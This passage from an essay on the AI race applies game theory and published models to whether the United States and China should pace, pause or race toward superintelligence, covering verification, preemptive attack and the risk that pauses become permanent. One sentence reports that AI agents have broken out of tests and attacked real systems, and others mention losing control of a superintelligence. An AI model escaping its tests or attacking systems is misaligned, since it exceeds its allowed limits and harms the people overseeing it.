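If China paces, the United States now does better by pacing too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If China accelerates, the United States still prefers to accelerate, because −1 is better than −2. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one where both countries pace and one where both accelerate, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

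The amount of trust this takes depends on the damage. Call the shared damage d. If the rival paces, pacing is better than accelerating by d − 2. If the rival accelerates, pacing is worse by 1. A country should therefore pace when:

probability that the rival paces > 1 / (d − 1)

With damage of 3, pacing is better for a country only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pace. With damage of 5, a 25 percent chance is enough, and with damage of 11, a 10 percent chance is. If the damage is 2 or less, accelerating is at least as good as pacing, even against a rival who is certain to pace.

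Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the second game a trust dilemma and argue that it fits a race to superintelligence better than the first. In their version, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other country gets 0. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it is more than about 11 percent confident that its rival will too. They think this suggests that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

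But they also describe a case where a cautious government would go ahead. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of the superintelligence it is about to build, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will take the 10 percent risk. To change its mind, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

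### Facts that decide which game it is

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model to find out when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. Each of two countries either races or pauses. If the winner raced, it has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, while a winner that paused has no chance of causing one. Winning safely is worth 1, which sets the scale for the harm from a catastrophe.

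If two equal rivals both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. In one version of the model, a country that races alone raises its chance to about 82 percent. If the winner takes everything, pausing together is worth 0.5 to each country, and racing alone is worth:

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × cost of a catastrophe)

The two are equal when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Below that threshold, each country races whatever the other does. The table gives this threshold and a second one, above which both countries would pause even without trust. The figures come from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues.

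| Situation | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser still gets 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| A lead in capability matters less to who wins | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| One country has a 73% chance of winning if both act alike | 2.8 | 4.3 |

Between the two thresholds, the countries are in the trust game. A smaller prize for winning makes it easier to pause. More uncertainty about what winning takes also makes it easier, because a country then gains less by cutting corners.

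The last row is a problem for anyone who hopes to negotiate from strength. If a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning is good, equal rivals could agree to pause, but unequal ones could not. The weaker country would have only a 27 percent chance of winning if both paused, but a 62 percent chance if it raced while the leader paused. China's cool reaction to Amodei's plan is what the model would predict if Chinese leaders think they are behind and aren't especially afraid of an accident.

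So which game applies depends on how damaging and widespread an accident would be, how much the winner gains, how far ahead one rival is, and what each can find out about the other. The evidence on economic gains favours pacing, since a follower can rent or copy much of what a leader invents, and most forecasts imply that a two-year delay would do little economic harm. The military gain might be much larger. AI agents have already broken out of tests and attacked real systems, but no such accident is known to have caused a disaster on the scale Amodei fears.

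Governments act on what they believe about these facts. Trump told Huang that robots are "not going to be taking over the world", so he is playing the first game. Amodei also thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but he expects accidents to harm everybody. The two men disagree at least as much about this shared damage as about China.

Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium now but expect more room as fear of AI grows. Much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. In their model, countries decide only once and a pause removes the danger completely. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

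### Why a rival might attack

The case for racing usually relies on the decisive military advantage that superintelligence might bring. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, but argue that a rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to act before the project was complete. It might attack data centres and chip factories with hackers or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. It might also steal the model and so gain a superintelligence that the leader had paid to develop.

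They see three ways for the leader to escape this problem. The rival might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might keep its project secret, which is difficult when the project needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that an attack would follow. Political leaders tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction, and they couldn't be sure that an attack would end the other side's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over computers that seemed harmless. In a similar case, American officials considered destroying China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. But President Kennedy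 risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take such a risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. An attack therefore seems unlikely now, but would become more likely as one country came close to winning.

The argument works only against people who believe AI could give one country a decisive advantage. Someone who thinks AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, has less reason to fear an attack and less reason to race.

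Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote that paper with a third author, had earlier made a broader case in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). They argued that racing would make nuclear war more likely and leave less time for safety research. They also argued that its supporters exaggerate the benefits of winning, because the winner might not be able to dominate the losers and spies could make any lead short-lived. They concluded that cooperation, perhaps backed by some deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much less risk.

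It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. In the trust game, for example, if American leaders put the chance that China will pace at 10 percent when it is really 60 percent, they will accelerate, and China will then do the same. However, Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

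### When going faster is safer

Slowing down also has risks, because it could prolong the kind of dangerous period that Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell hope faster growth would shorten. For example, the threat of engineered pandemics might last until AI helps people detect and treat new diseases quickly.

But rushing can add one danger while it shortens another. Suppose the world runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every year until it has safe superintelligence, and that rushing to build it adds a single 10 percent risk. Taking two years longer means two more years of the yearly risk, and to make up for that, the extra time has to reduce the risk from rushing from 10 percent to about 8.2 percent. That is a modest reduction, and Amodei expects a much larger one. But if the slowdown adds ten years, the 10 percent risk has to fall to about half a percent. A long slowdown is therefore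 much harder to justify than a short one, unless the yearly risk is lower or the risk from rushing is higher than assumed here.

Pacing could also prolong the period in which models are already good at hacking and defenders have not caught up. Amodei acknowledges that whether this matters depends on what people do with the time.

### Whether a rival would cheat

Accelerationists have good historical reasons to worry about cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors. The two superpowers did allow inspections under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. That treaty lasted three decades, until the United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew.

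Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare. It is worst for technologies that are widely used by both armies and civilians, and Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because they expect that a project to build it would be distinct from ordinary AI work and would need data centres that satellites can see.

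Developing more capable AI has become harder to distinguish from selling existing AI. The companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public, and the same kinds of chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Satellite images can't show which of these the chips are being used for. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies regularly disclose how they use their computers and that independent auditors check the figures. A limit could then apply only to research that makes models more capable.

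| Use of a company's computers, in their example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguards | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that a 15 percent cap on such research, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. Auditors could start in American companies quite soon. China would have to agree to let auditors into its companies, and so far the two governments have got no further than a hotline.

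Even good audits may not work for ever. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, with no large data centre to inspect.

### Whether a pause would ever end

The other strong reply is that a pause might become permanent. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position. During a pause, investors could put their money elsewhere, engineers could find other jobs and companies with large debts could go bankrupt. Politicians who had stopped AI would also take the blame for any accident after restarting it and get little credit for the growth.

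Accelerationists' favourite example is nuclear power. American regulators authorised no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, a period that began just before the accident at Three Mile Island. Fear was only part of the reason, because high costs and weak demand for electricity had already led companies to cancel orders. Genetically modified crops are a clearer example of fear holding back a technology. The European Union stopped approving them in 1998 and started again in 2004, but European farmers still grow very few.

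Other pauses did end. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments. In February 1975, they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, after which the work resumed. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened in 1976. The pause was short, and scientists who wanted to continue set the conditions for ending it. A pause in AI with a fixed end date, or clear conditions for restarting, would have a better chance of ending than one that lasted until everybody felt safe.

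Even a small chance that a delay becomes permanent matters. If AI would add 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, a two-year delay leaves output 0.6 percent lower, while never getting that growth leaves it 5.8 percent lower after 20 years. A 10 percent chance of a permanent delay therefore nearly doubles the expected loss, to about 1.1 percent. This estimate is somewhat too high, since people would keep finding uses for the models they already had.

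The argument is weaker against pacing than against a pause. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, a company would have more than two and a half times as much computing power for its customers. That could bring in revenue to pay its debts, although prices would fall if every company did the same. Investors betting on superintelligence would still have less reason to pay for the next round of data centres.

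### Slowing down alone

Sacks advises worried companies to simply slow down, but he doesn't account for the other players. In both games, a country that slows down while its rival accelerates gets the worst result. However, a country that is ahead can slow down for a while without losing its lead. If American laboratories were nine months ahead and halved their speed, Chinese laboratories working at full speed would catch up after 18 months.

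Chinese companies might take longer to catch up. Hyams points out that they own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and have relied heavily on distilling American models, so they would probably slow down if American companies did. If half of their progress came from copying, and that half slowed as much as American progress did, they would need three years to catch up.

In his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a "healthy lead" and use part of it for safety at the most dangerous moment. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes both that China would not attack first and that the American government would want to use its lead for safety. Trump's answer to Amodei supports the second objection, since Trump wants to keep the lead.

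Some accelerationists want to slow down because they expect it to make progress faster overall. Rao sums up his case for pacing as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying about not rushing. This could prove true for political reasons. Suppose that each year of racing carries a 10 percent chance of an accident so frightening that governments stop AI for five years. The average delay is then 0.5 years for every year of racing. If pacing makes progress 20 percent slower but cuts the chance of such an accident to 3 percent, the average delay is 0.35 years, with 0.2 from slower progress and 0.15 from accidents. But if the chance of an accident under racing were 5 percent, the average delay from racing would be 0.25 years, and racing would be faster than pacing.
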